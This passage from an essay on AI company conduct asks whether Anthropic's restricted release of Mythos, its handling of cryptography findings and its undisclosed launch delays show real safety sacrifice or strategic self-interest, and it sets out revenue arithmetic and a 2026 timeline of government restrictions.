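If this is right, Anthropic may have given up very little. Suppose its chips can handle 1,000 tasks a day with an older model, sold for $1 each. If each Mythos task needs five times as much computing and sells for $5, the same chips can handle 200 Mythos tasks a day, and revenue is $1,000 either way.

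| Daily demand for the older model | Revenue if Mythos is withheld | Revenue if Mythos is released | Cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks or more | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 600 tasks | $600 | $1,000 | $400 |

If a Mythos task uses as much computing as five tasks on older models and earns as much as all five, Anthropic loses no revenue by withholding Mythos while every chip is busy. It loses revenue only if chips would otherwise stand idle. Outsiders don't know how much computing Mythos needed or how many chips Anthropic had to spare, but the tightened limits suggest that it had few.

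The chip shortage does not fully explain what Anthropic did. A company that was only short of chips could have sold the model to the highest bidders or put customers on a waiting list. It would not have needed to choose partners by their importance to computer security and give them free use. The shortage probably reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by being cautious, but was probably not the reason for its caution. Anthropic could have removed some of the doubt by publishing how much of its capacity a general release would have used.

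#### How the cost became a benefit

Anthropic may have lost sales that spring by keeping Mythos scarce, but it also gained a good deal from doing so. Security teams at some of the world's largest companies used its newest model for free, which also served as a trial for future customers. The US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in the chiefs of major banks to discuss the danger. The government also wanted to use the model, although it had labelled the company a risk. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries while the company and the Pentagon were still in court.

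Part of the loss fell on non-partners. A hospital or small software firm without access had to wait for others to find and repair flaws in the products it used, and foreign governments had to negotiate for access. Defenders without the tool could not prepare for attackers who might soon have it, which is a more serious form of Cohen's complaint about GPT-2. Access was also difficult to control. On the day of the announcement, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos, which reflects on Anthropic's security more than on its motives.

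Anthropic did not keep such abilities from the public for long. By June 12 customers were using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the second of which had stronger safeguards. Critics saw the release as the last step in a familiar strategy. A quick release also fits Anthropic's stated purpose of giving defenders a head start, whose length it had not specified. Outsiders could have judged more easily between these explanations if Anthropic had said in April what had to happen before a release, such as partners fixing a certain share of the flaws. In 2019 Zhang had similarly urged OpenAI to commit to a release date.

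The government then imposed a cost that Anthropic had not chosen.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Trump administration bars foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those who work for American companies |
| June 13 | Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | Anthropic says the government will let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
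| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 is available worldwide again |

Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that no AI company has done more than Anthropic to warn the public, and none has had its warnings turned against it so brutally. The European Union gained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, but lost it within days. Ferren argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that such restrictions undermine America's own cybersecurity.

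Anthropic deserves no credit for a sacrifice that others forced on it. The episode is still relevant to the marketing theory, because it shows that advertising a product as dangerous can lead a government to take it off the market. Anthropic had just been through the dispute with the Pentagon, so in April it could foresee that risk at least vaguely. A purely commercial company might have talked about its model's skill at finding flaws and said less about attackers.

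Limited releases are becoming normal. In late June, OpenAI initially offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. Restricted launches, like published safety frameworks, will be weaker evidence of a developer's beliefs as officials come to expect them.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic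 and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

By restricting access, the companies gave up some scientific credit, and perhaps the prestige of a spectacular result. But they kept the knowledge and can go on adding to it, and they avoid blame for a wave of attacks and stay on better terms with the government. The restriction mostly harms outside cryptographers, who can't check the weaknesses or start replacing whatever is broken. It is very weak evidence of sincere concern, because almost any large company would have kept such findings quiet: its own business depends on working encryption, and publishing an attack could expose it to ruinous lawsuits.

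A pause would have been much better evidence, because it would have meant falling behind just after each company had seen how much progress the other had made. This case therefore points the other way from Mythos. The two companies took a precaution that required little sacrifice but did not announce a pause, even though a security agency had asked for one.

There are respectable reasons for continuing the research. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Her reason was that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a developer that fears catastrophe should keep looking for weaknesses so that defenders learn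 of them first. A developer that only wants to stay ahead would make the same argument and, in this case, the same decision. The companies may also have slowed some of the work without saying so.

### Decisions that outsiders never see

The public can't see a product that a company decides not to build. In The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), Altman described a dangerous AI that his company had built and would never release. If he was right about the danger, withholding it may have been more cautious than the staged release of GPT-2, but outsiders can't tell what the system would have earned or whether it would have worked as a product. Without such details, his account is little more than a claim that any company could make.

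Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days because its testers could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Ten days is a long time in this industry, but outsiders would not have noticed anything unusual about the launch. Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room* recounts the episode, which is publicly known mainly because people at the company, including Logan Graham, who leads the testing team, later told a journalist about it.

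Companies also choose which of these occasions to make public. Suppose a developer holds back ten products over several years. Announcing five of the decisions would make it look responsible, while announcing the other five would reveal trade secrets or embarrass it. If it announces only four of the first five, outsiders see four cautious acts, all of which brought it some credit. A critic could then conclude that the company is cautious only when it benefits, although six of its ten sacrifices brought it no benefit.

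The same secrecy hides recklessness, since companies don't announce that they shortened a test to meet a launch date or sold to a customer whom a more careful rival had turned down. Counting known acts of caution therefore favours companies that talk a lot about themselves, as Anthropic does more than most.

Evaluators who work inside a company could fill some of the gap. METR's staff at Anthropic could keep a dated list of launches that the company delayed or cancelled over safety, with the company's estimate at the time of how much revenue it would lose. They could publish the list after a year or two, when its commercial secrets are out of date.
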